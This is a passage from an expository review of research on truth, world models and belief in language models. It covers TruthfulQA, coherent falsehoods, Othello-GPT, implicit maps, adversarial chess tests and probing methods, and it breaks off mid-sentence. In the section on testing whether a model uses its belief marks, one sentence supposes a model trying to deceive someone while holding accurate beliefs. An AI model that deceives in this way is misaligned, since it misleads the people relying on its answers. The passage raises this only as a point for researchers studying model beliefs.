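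To look for this in an existing model, Joshi and colleagues used *TruthfulQA*, a test of common misconceptions by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). They gave its questions to Alpaca, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained probes on its activations from before it began to answer. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with a score of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Since the answer did not exist yet, the probe must have picked up something about the question, and they suggest this was its style or a false assumption built into it.

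In their second experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca on correct answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Because the test questions concerned facts unrelated to those in training, Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model had switched to imitating a different kind of author. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the correct answer to many of the questions is some form of "no", so the model may partly have learned to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still clearly lowered it, to 31%.

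A third experiment tested where a persona might come from. Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on equations from several named agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator truly meant addition, op(3, 2) would be 5, but an agent who took it for subtraction would give 1. In one version of the data, some agents were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. The network then predicted that an agent who had been right about three operators would also be right about a fourth, even though the training data did not show that agent using it. In the other version, each agent was right about a different set of operators. Every true meaning still occurred in the data, but the network did not generalise truthfulness to the fourth operator. It even predicted that the most truthful of the new agents would get that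 operator wrong, because the most similar agent in training had done so.

The arithmetic network also seems to have computed both answers before outputting one. Probes on the activations just before the answer recovered the true result with over 90% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation did much worse. If large models work similarly, they may represent the true answer even when they output a false one. But this network was tiny and a token named the agent, so the result may not carry over.

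Both groups describe the same kind of reduction in loss but differ over how a network achieves it. In Joshi and colleagues' account, surface features may identify the author, whereas the artificial language has no such features, so the network must compare claims with stored facts. When surface features help predict whether a text is true, checking its claims reduces loss by less. Suppose that half of all texts are true, that knowing T reduces loss by 1 bit, and that style reveals T correctly 90% of the time. Reading style then reduces loss by 0.53 bits, and checking facts can reduce it by only another 0.47. Real text contains many such features, so when researchers look for truth in a model, part of what they find may be closer to reputability.

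### Falsehoods that follow a rule

False attributes are random in the artificial language, but many real falsehoods follow a pattern. Astrology and many conspiracy theories are coherent falsehoods, meaning false systems of claims that follow a consistent, learnable rule. Suppose the false texts in the artificial language always gave the same wrong attribute for each subject, such as Rome for France and Madrid for Italy. A predictor that could identify which system a text used would be certain of the second attribute in either case, while one that could not would have a loss of H₂(ρ), so the saving would again be H₂(ρ). However, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change the calculation. Pretraining would reward the network for telling the two systems apart, but nothing in the loss would identify which one was true.

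Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how networks handle contradictory data of this kind. The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. For "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x", the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random version, the incorrect solution contains an arbitrary mistake and might end in 2x + 11. In the coherent version, every incorrect solution to a given type of problem contains the same mistake, such as the rule that a(b + c) equals ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and the answer into 2x + 5.

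Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is biased. If a problem has ten possible errors, a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its data may give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. It then wins every comparison without preferring the truth. Krestnikov therefore counts all the errors that the program generating the corpus could have produced:

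share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. Matching the frequencies minimises predictive loss, so any score above 50% must come from how networks learn.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise comparisons won | Random errors: share for the correct solution | Coherent errors: share for the correct solution |
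|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, and 59.4% with a second corpus. This is a real preference, but much smaller than the pairwise figure of 87.4% suggests. The measure reads too low for small networks. When Krestnikov trained networks on a similar corpus without errors, the correct solution got 99.7% at the largest size but only 64.1% at the smallest. The low shares for the smaller networks therefore do not mean that they favored incorrect solutions.

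The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any network size. Networks favoured it in slightly under 50% of comparisons, mainly because the incorrect solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When the two solutions were the same length, the largest network favoured the correct one in 49.3% of comparisons. When the false system supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, networks favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they favoured it in 90%. Each problem here has only one possible error, so the pairwise measure is fair. Krestnikov also found no preference for the true version in Wikipedia paragraphs after replacing names consistently, with every "France" becoming "Japan" and every "Paris" becoming "Tokyo".

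The one exception was a false rule that added a constant to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. It lost to the correct solution, which scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it remains unclear which properties of a false rule matter.

A further experiment varied only how predictable the errors were. Each incorrect answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus an offset. In one version of the corpus, the offset was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add, so a network could learn to predict the error. Krestnikov scored every version against the same set of possible errors, about 17 per problem. In networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 55% to 57% with random errors and 43% to 45% with learnable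 ones.

This learnable-selector control supports the idea that networks filter out errors they cannot predict and keep those they can, but it does not show that they came to prefer the false rule. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule selected, with about 65% of the probability shared between the two at 474 million parameters. The correct answer's overall share was low partly because other wrong answers also received probability. This low share may also reflect less confidence in the arithmetic. Krestnikov did not keep the data that could distinguish these explanations.

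The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its current version does. Predictive loss is equivalent to the length of a compressed text, and one correct rule takes less space than thousands of unrelated errors, so compression could explain why models favor correct answers. Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm this but has withdrawn both as evidence for it. The first drew each problem's error from several false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at 48%. The second used a single false rule and increased the number of constants a network would have to store to follow it. The correct answer gained on the one error in the corpus, but not on the full set of possible errors. Compression is still Krestnikov's motivation for the work, but the experiments did not measure it.

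### Imitating human misconceptions

Many human misconceptions resemble the coherent condition, because people repeat them in much the same words. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability under the distribution of the training text. They contrast this with ordinary failures to learn, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A better model would make fewer mistakes of that kind, but it should be more likely to repeat common misconceptions, because it models human text more accurately.

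TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model in the study was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

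Part of this pattern could be an artefact, since Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. But larger versions of other models also did worse, even though those models had played no part in the selection. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, so the form of the questions was not the problem. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference. These checks make imitation the most likely explanation for much of the effect, though probably not for every question.

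Joshi and colleagues cite later work in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size. This is compatible with imitation, because a large enough model may get better at detecting when a question calls for imitating a careful author, or may have been trained on more text that debunks the myths.

Researchers still use TruthfulQA in 2026. *CHORD* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting false answers, uses it because it lists known wrong answers alongside the right ones. But the test has become a less reliable measure of what models have learned about truth. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that test material is in training data, so a model may do well because it has seen the questions before. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses the problem that an answer's wording can reveal whether it is true. If myths usually appear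 as plain assertions and corrections as denials, a model can choose the denial without knowing anything about the subject. One remedy is to write false answers that contain negations and hedges, but this is difficult because negating a myth produces a true statement, such as "Ostriches do not bury their heads in sand."

### Predicting who says what

These results fit together if one writes the best prediction as an average over the kinds of author who might be speaking:

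p(x | C) = Σₛ p(s | C) p(x | C, s)

Here C is the text so far, x is the continuation and s is a kind of author. Suppose believers in the superstition write 70% of the texts in which someone asks about a broken mirror, and sceptics write the rest. Believers mention bad luck 90% of the time, and sceptics do so 5% of the time. The best probability for "bad luck" is then about 0.65. If the text so far looks like a science column, and believers write only 5% of such texts, the probability falls to about 0.09, even though the predictor has no new information about mirrors.

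Pretraining therefore rewards predicting who says what. Knowing what is true can help with both factors in the sum. It helps the model identify the author when earlier claims can be checked against stored facts and style has not already revealed who the author is. It helps the model predict what the author will say when that kind of author usually gets the facts right, or gets them wrong in a way that depends on the facts. If the author follows a self-contained false system, such as astrology, the model can use the system's own rules to predict the text instead.

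A model trained in this way may represent a fact accurately and still answer with the misconception, because the prompt suggests an author who believes it. If so, changing the prompt should change the answer, and to some extent it does. GPT-3 reached its best result on TruthfulQA, 58% true answers, only with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. But 21% of its answers with that prompt were both true and informative, and the prompts that Lin and colleagues tried did not significantly change that share. The gain in truthfulness came largely from noncommittal answers, so it is weak evidence that GPT-3 represented the right answers.

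## Whether prediction produces a model of the world

Researchers cannot easily find out what GPT-3 represented about those questions, because nobody has a complete record of the facts behind ordinary text. In a board game or a simulated solar system, they know the exact state at every step and can compare it with what a network has learned. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small artificial domains. It concerns world models, which are internal representations of a domain's states and rules that a model uses to make its predictions.

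### Tests for a world model

Suppose a network reads the moves of a board game and predicts a legal next move. It might use a lookup table that stores a continuation for every sequence of moves in the training data. It might use local heuristics, which are rules that each work only in some positions, such as "after a move to this corner, the square beside it is usually free". Or it might keep track of the whole board and work out the legal moves from the rules of the game.

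If there are far too many possible games to store, a network that succeeds on new games can't be relying on a lookup table. It is harder to tell whether the network uses heuristics or a world model. One test is whether a probe can read the state of the board from the network's activations. Researchers can then test whether the network uses that information by changing the activations so that the probe reads a different board, and checking whether the predicted moves suit the new board. A set of heuristics could pass both tests if it worked out the board square by square.

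A further test is whether a network stays coherent in unfamiliar cases. Two games that reach the same position, with the same player to move, have the same legal continuations, no matter how unusual the earlier moves were. A network that applies the rules to the position will treat the two games alike, while one that relies on heuristics that fit common games will probably fail in some unusual ones.

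### Predictive states

A reader often can't tell exactly what state a text's source is in. A predictor can at most work out the predictive state, which is the probability of each of the source's hidden states given the text so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source of zeros and ones that has three hidden states. In the first state, the source outputs 0 and moves to the second. In the second, it outputs 1 and moves to the third. In the third, it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to the first. The output therefore repeats the pattern 0, 1, random.

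An observer who knows these rules but starts watching partway through should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol they see is 1. The first state never produces a 1, the second always does, and the third does half the time, so the 1 is twice as likely to have come from the second state as from the third. The source moves to the next state after each symbol, so it is now in the third state with probability 2/3 and in the first with probability 1/3.

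Suppose the next symbol is 0. The first state always writes 0 and the third does so half the time, so they are equally likely to have written it (1/3 × 1 = 2/3 × 1/2), and the source is now equally likely to be in the second state or the first. If the symbol after that is 1, only the second state can have written it, so the observer knows the source is now in the third.

The same calculation works for any source of this kind. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i writes x and moves to state j. If η is the row of probabilities before the observer sees x, the new row is

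η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Two predictive states can give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. If the observer's first two symbols are 1 and 0, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true if they are 0 and 1, because the source is then about to toss its coin. But the symbol after next has a 75% chance of being 1 in the first case and is certain to be 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only the forecast for the next symbol would soon make worse predictions.

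### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer computes predictive states when it is trained only to predict the next token. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. Each state produces a different letter most often, about 77% of the time, and at each step the source has a 90% chance of staying in the same state. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should give the state that mostly produces A a probability of 85%. If a B follows, the probabilities become about 36% for that state, 59% for the state that mostly produces B and 5% for the third.

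Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. When the observer sees an A, the update rule maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. B and C produce two more copies. Each further letter produces copies of these copies, so the possible predictive states form a fractal. The researchers could calculate this pattern from the source alone, before examining the network.

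They then recorded the network's final-layer activations for every possible input and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on only 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the predictive states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone could not have produced the fractal. The fractal also became sharper during training as the predictive loss fell.

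A second source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 predictive states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The trained network represented these states well across all its layers combined, but not in any single layer. Distances between the represented states closely matched distances between the true predictive states (R² = 0.95). They matched distances between next-bit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that make no difference to the next-bit forecast.

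These results show that the information was present, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used it to update its predictions. Their sources also had only three to five hidden states. A board game or natural language would have far more hidden states than a model's vectors have dimensions, so a model could at best store a compressed version of this information. Perfect prediction also does not require this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second source perfectly without representing its predictive states linearly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

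### Differences that leave no trace in the text

Suppose the zero-one-random source generates each random symbol by tossing one of two fair coins, silver or copper, chosen at random each time. The source now has four hidden states instead of three, but every string of symbols has the same probability as before. Knowing which coin is in use never changes the best prediction, so its value of information is zero.

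In general, two hidden states i and j are equivalent for a predictor if

P(future text | i) = P(future text | j)

for every possible future text. A network that merges two such states can reach the same loss as one that separates them, so predictive loss does not favour separating them. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden sources can generate the same distribution of text. They expect a network to represent the states of the smallest one.

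Text prediction cannot recover facts that left no trace in the text. What Julius Caesar ate on a certain morning is such a fact if nobody recorded it and it affected nothing that anyone later wrote. Prediction also cannot correct an error that every surviving document repeats, such as a forged date.

### Othello-GPT

In most board games, the moves so far determine the position, and the position determines which moves are legal. A predictive state for legal moves is therefore little more than the position. Othello is a useful test because one move can change many squares. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another of the player's own discs, and the list of moves doesn't include these flips.

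Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced this test in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a transformer, now called Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves that did not include the rules or mention a board. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Later researchers mostly studied the version trained on games in which each move was a random legal one, so its training rewarded predicting legal moves, regardless of how good they were.

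The researchers could recover the board from the activations, but only with non-linear probes, as Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. This left some doubt about whether the network itself represented the board, because a non-linear probe can do part of the calculation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg removed much of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The earlier probes had labelled each disc as black or white. When they instead labelled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe recovered the board almost perfectly.

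Intervention experiments suggested that the network also used this representation. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, altered the activations along the directions that linear probes had learned, as if a disc on the board had changed. The network then almost always predicted moves legal in the altered position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the board.

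The later dispute is mainly about how the network works out the board. The 2024 analysis *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found many separate rules that each covered a small part of the board. It concluded that the network probably had no single general procedure for flipping discs, though it could not rule one out. A reader commented that such a collection may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. If so, the difference between heuristics and a world model is partly one of degree, and it matters more whether the rules together still give the right answer in unusual positions.

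### Accurate turns and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn a coherent map of Manhattan. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, converted taxi rides into lists of directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The transformers predicted a possible turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location.

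The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the networks' routes implied. It looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in physically impossible directions, and others crossed above their neighbours where there are no flyovers. Route-finding also failed when the researchers forced the networks to take detours.

The near-perfect score is compatible with the impossible map. Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor has recovered the rules of such a domain if and only if it is right, after every possible sequence, about which tokens can come next. But a predictor that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of them. In their example, a version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 still predicts a legal move in over 99% of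 positions, because columns are rarely full.

Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, while routes that end at different intersections should differ in at least one, though the difference may appear only after many turns. Vafa and colleagues turned these requirements into two measures, and on both the networks' maps were far less coherent than their next-turn accuracy suggested. They found the same mismatch for Othello and for logic puzzles.

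### Orbits without a law of gravity

In a related study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. It predicted the planets' orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then studied the network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to learn when a few examples are consistent with several. Someone who knows mechanics needs only a few examples to see how the force on a planet depends on the masses and the distance. So the researchers fine-tuned the network on a small set of forces and examined its predictions for the rest, which were poor. The formula they found to fit these predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems.

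For domains with a finite number of states, the researchers used a simpler method. They gave every state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few labelled examples and checked its predictions for the rest. A network that represents inputs by state should usually give the same label to two inputs that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to two that lead to different states. In Othello, the networks grouped positions by which moves were legal next, not by the whole board.

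The planetary result is weaker evidence against world models than it first appears. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse around the sun. Kepler's geometric laws predict such orbits as well as Newton's do, so training on predictive loss did not particularly favor representing force. A more demanding test would include planets that noticeably disturb each other's paths. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that even a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens did not learn gravitational forces, and that the reason was still unclear. The paper looks for an explanation in the inductive biases of transformers.

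The errors in the street map are harder to explain, because a missing or invented street leads directly to wrong predictions on some routes. Training therefore rewarded the networks for learning the structure, but they did not fully learn it.

### Opponents that look for mistakes

Average accuracy is weak evidence about rare positions, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them deliberately. They call a chess-playing network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves that allows a reply, so one counterexample shows that a network is unsound. They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, on up to 16 million games. In ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

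In the most effective attack, a program plays white and always picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to its most likely illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves. Against one trained to predict the next token in ten million random games, the program forced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more reliable, with the attack succeeding in less than 40% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this network was just steering games back to familiar positions, because it had learned to make good moves as well as legal ones. When they started games with 60 random moves instead of an opening from the training data, the attack succeeded in 86% of them.

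They also used a linear probe to read the board from the final-layer activations. An attack designed to make this reading inaccurate was often no better at causing illegal moves than an opponent moving at random. When it did cause one, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe read. For the three networks trained only to predict the next token on the largest datasets, this happened more than 80% of the time. The final activations thus often contained a board that contradicted the network's own move, although no rater had rewarded the network for anything.

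Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their chess networks the board representation plays no causal role in choosing the move. This seems to conflict with the interventions on Othello-GPT. One possible explanation is that the chess probe read only the last layer, where a network may already have turned the position into a move. Earlier layers might still use the board. The chess result does show that a network's output can disagree with an accurate probe.

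### Why a model may learn more than the next token needs

A network trained only to predict the next token could apparently ignore any square that has no effect on the next move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why it doesn't. They trace three routes by which the loss can strengthen a feature at some position in a text:

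- **Direct learning:** the feature improves the prediction of the very next token.
- **Pre-caching:** attention at later positions can copy the feature, so errors on later tokens also send a gradient back to it.
- **Circuit sharing:** the network applies the same parameters at every position, so a calculation that helps in one place also runs in places where it doesn't help.

Rofin and colleagues retrained an Othello network and measured how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each contributed to its representation of each square. Direct learning had a clear positive effect for squares that affected the next legal moves. For the other squares, its effect was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing still strengthened the representation. Probes could therefore read these squares better than chance, though less accurately than the rest. This helps reconcile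 the earlier findings. The network represents the whole board to some extent, but it represents the parts that matter for the next move more reliably, which is the same bias Vafa and colleagues found.

In language, pre-caching seems to matter for more than grammar. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and blocked all gradients from later tokens to earlier positions, which raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and other simple syntax still worked about as well as before, so the models must have lost something less local than simple syntax.

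There is also a theoretical reason to expect next-token training to capture longer patterns. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) consider a checking program that reads k tokens at a time and tries to tell a model's text from real text. Let α be the difference between how often it flags the model's text and how often it flags real text. They show that one could use the program to make the suspicious continuations less probable, which would lower the loss per token by at least

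α² / (4k)

when the loss uses natural logarithms. So if no slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss, no checking program of limited size can do much better than chance. The theorem covers recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, and it assumes that training really finds the lowest loss for each size. It also concerns only the text that a model produces, not how the model produces it.

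### Why it may learn less than the full structure

By the same formula, fixing a flaw may reduce the loss only slightly. If a program that reads ten tokens at a time has an advantage of 0.1, the formula guarantees a reduction of only 0.00025 per token. Training may leave such a flaw in place, just as it may fail to teach a fact that rarely helps prediction. A false street in Manhattan barely raises a network's loss if few training routes go there.

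Transformers also have less need for a compact state because they can look back at earlier tokens, whereas a recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into its memory. As Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, next-token training therefore does not guarantee that a transformer gathers the full predictive state in one place. They train the transformer to also predict its next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, each vector must contain everything in the past that bears on the future. The Mess3 network developed something similar without this extra training, so ordinary training can produce a compact state even though it doesn't have to.

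A network may also learn individual facts without the rule that connects them. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built worlds of 1,024 states with two actions, left and right, which undo each other, so if going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 leads back to state 2. They trained transformers on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the other 5%, all of which could be inferred from the rest. When the networks saw every intermediate state, they learned all the training transitions but got less than 1% of the unseen ones right. When the researchers hid the intermediate states, so that the networks had to work out the combined effect of two actions, accuracy on the unseen transitions rose to at least 93%.

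Language models fine-tuned on facts about renamed people showed a similar pattern. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models could almost never name a grandparent unless the training text had explicitly called that person a grandparent. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they succeeded 73% of the time. The second wording nearly states the answer, and in an artificial world, removing such shortcuts lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%. Even so, whether a model learns a rule seems to depend on how the text presents the facts as well as on which facts it contains. Pretraining data mixes both kinds of wording, so these experiments don't show how often ordinary pretraining fails in this way.

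Some structure takes too much computation to work out. Cao and Vempala give the example of a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone can easily write such documents by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model predicting the text in order gets the product first and must factor it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that when the primes are large. Once the numbers are large enough, a model of fixed size will fail to complete the sentence, even though the product determines its factors and even if the training data contained only correct answers.

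## When an internal representation counts as a belief

A belief must involve more than stored information, because a network may carry information without acting on it. For example, a probe read a board position from the activations of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, but the networks made moves that were illegal in that position.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that belief also requires an internal representation of truth. This is a mechanism that marks claims as true or false, or assigns them a level of confidence, and whose output helps determine what the model writes. A network can have a world model without such a mechanism. For example, a network that tracks the discs on an Othello board represents the state of the board, but it need not mark any claim about the board as true.

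### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein judge an internal representation by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful they think it is to call it belief-like.

*Accuracy* means that the marks are mostly right on questions whose answers the model should have learned, such as whether Paris is in France. People attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. However, a model trained only on text from a consistent fictional world with a flat Earth could have marks that are coherent, cover every subject and guide every answer, but are wrong about the real Earth. One might call its beliefs reasonable, given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but decided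 that this is much harder to test than truth. They allow that this requirement may suit models trained on specially prepared data.

*Coherence* means that the marks respect logic and meaning. If "Paris is in France" gets a high probability, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one. The marks should also extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and rewording a claim should not change its mark. A representation could mark almost every simple sentence correctly and still mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. Even if the model used both marks, nobody could say which side of the dog it believed the cup was on.

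*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the marks works across subjects. In some model, a high value along one direction might mean "true" for cities and "false" for numbers. The model could be accurate and coherent on both subjects and use the marks correctly in each, but a researcher who learned to read the marks from cities would misread every claim about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this criterion is pragmatic. Such a model would still have beliefs in some sense, and better tools might let researchers read its marks with a single method.

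*Use* means that the model relies on the marks as one relies on a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a forecaster who does very well by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The reversed forecasts may be accurate, coherent and available for every share, and they come entirely from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his original predictions. Similarly, a probe may turn a model's activations into correct verdicts that the model never uses.

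Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it, as they did with representations of Othello boards. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, it is raining and a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If shifting its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend the newspaper, it was probably using the mark. But it is not always clear how the output should change, because a model that is trying to deceive someone also does better with accurate beliefs, yet would write something quite different from an honest one.

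### Judging by behaviour

Many accounts of belief do not require anyone to examine what is inside the believer's head. Decision theorists such as Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed how to work out a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices, if those choices are consistent enough. Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that an interpreter should attribute whichever beliefs make the best sense of what someone says and does. Davidson thought this requires assuming that the person is right about most things. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion has a similar purpose.

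They look inside models anyway because a model may have no preferences from which to infer its beliefs, and it acts only through text, which leaves less behaviour to interpret. But researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a model, which they cannot do with a person. The lack of behaviour is less of a problem now that models search the web, use software and run code. Researchers can also learn from simpler choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles with graded attributes, then compared the attribute a model said had mattered most with the pattern of its choices.

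Researchers who examine a model's internal states still need to study its behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual procedure as listing the functions of a belief and then searching for an internal state that performs them. One of those functions is to guide action, so researchers can't establish that a model uses a state in this way without examining what the model does.

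Behaviour has a particular weakness as evidence about language models, though, because they can speak as almost anyone. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) summarises a 2023 response from Shanahan and colleagues, who treat a chatbot's speech as role play and avoid attributing human mental states to the chatbot. On this view, a chatbot says "I believe the Earth is round" because the line suits the part of a helpful assistant, as other lines would suit a pirate. This explains how the same model can argue for opposite positions with equal conviction, but it leaves open whether the model also represents the Earth's shape independently of the part, as an actor who plays a flat-earther usually has his own view.

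### Two probing methods and the word "not"

A probe that can separate true sentences from false ones may not have found the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether two existing methods find beliefs in LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters.

In the first method, by Azaria and Mitchell, the probe is a small neural network trained on labelled sentences. The sentences covered subjects such as animals, cities, companies and scientific facts, and Levinstein and Herrmann always tested the probe on a subject left out of its training. It was right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, depending on the layer. They then added "not", turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe whose output was unaffected by "not" would get most of these sentences wrong, so the probes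 may have been partly insensitive to it.

Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the affirmative versions of the same facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in slightly different ones.

The second method, Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search, does not need labels. It takes pairs of sentences, x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to give them scores that behave like probabilities. For each pair, the probe's loss is

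[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to one. Alone, it would let the probe score every sentence 0.5, so the second term rewards making one of the scores small. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme scores however confident the model is, so at best the probe can reveal which claims a model accepts, but not how strongly it accepts them.

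Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, but only 62% for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same basic design as current chatbots. On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved very low losses but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the probe had learned to recognise negation. It gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of the affirmative sentences were true. Burns and colleagues' method rescales the activations of each group of sentences to remove this cue, but that step did not work here. At an earlier layer, the probe reached a low loss using some other feature, and its accuracy was no better than chance.

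### Why coherence cannot single out truth

A better way of removing the cue might have fixed these probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the method has a deeper problem. For any claim x and any property, the probability that x is true and has the property, plus the probability that x is false or lacks the property, equals one. If the property is being commonly believed, this gives

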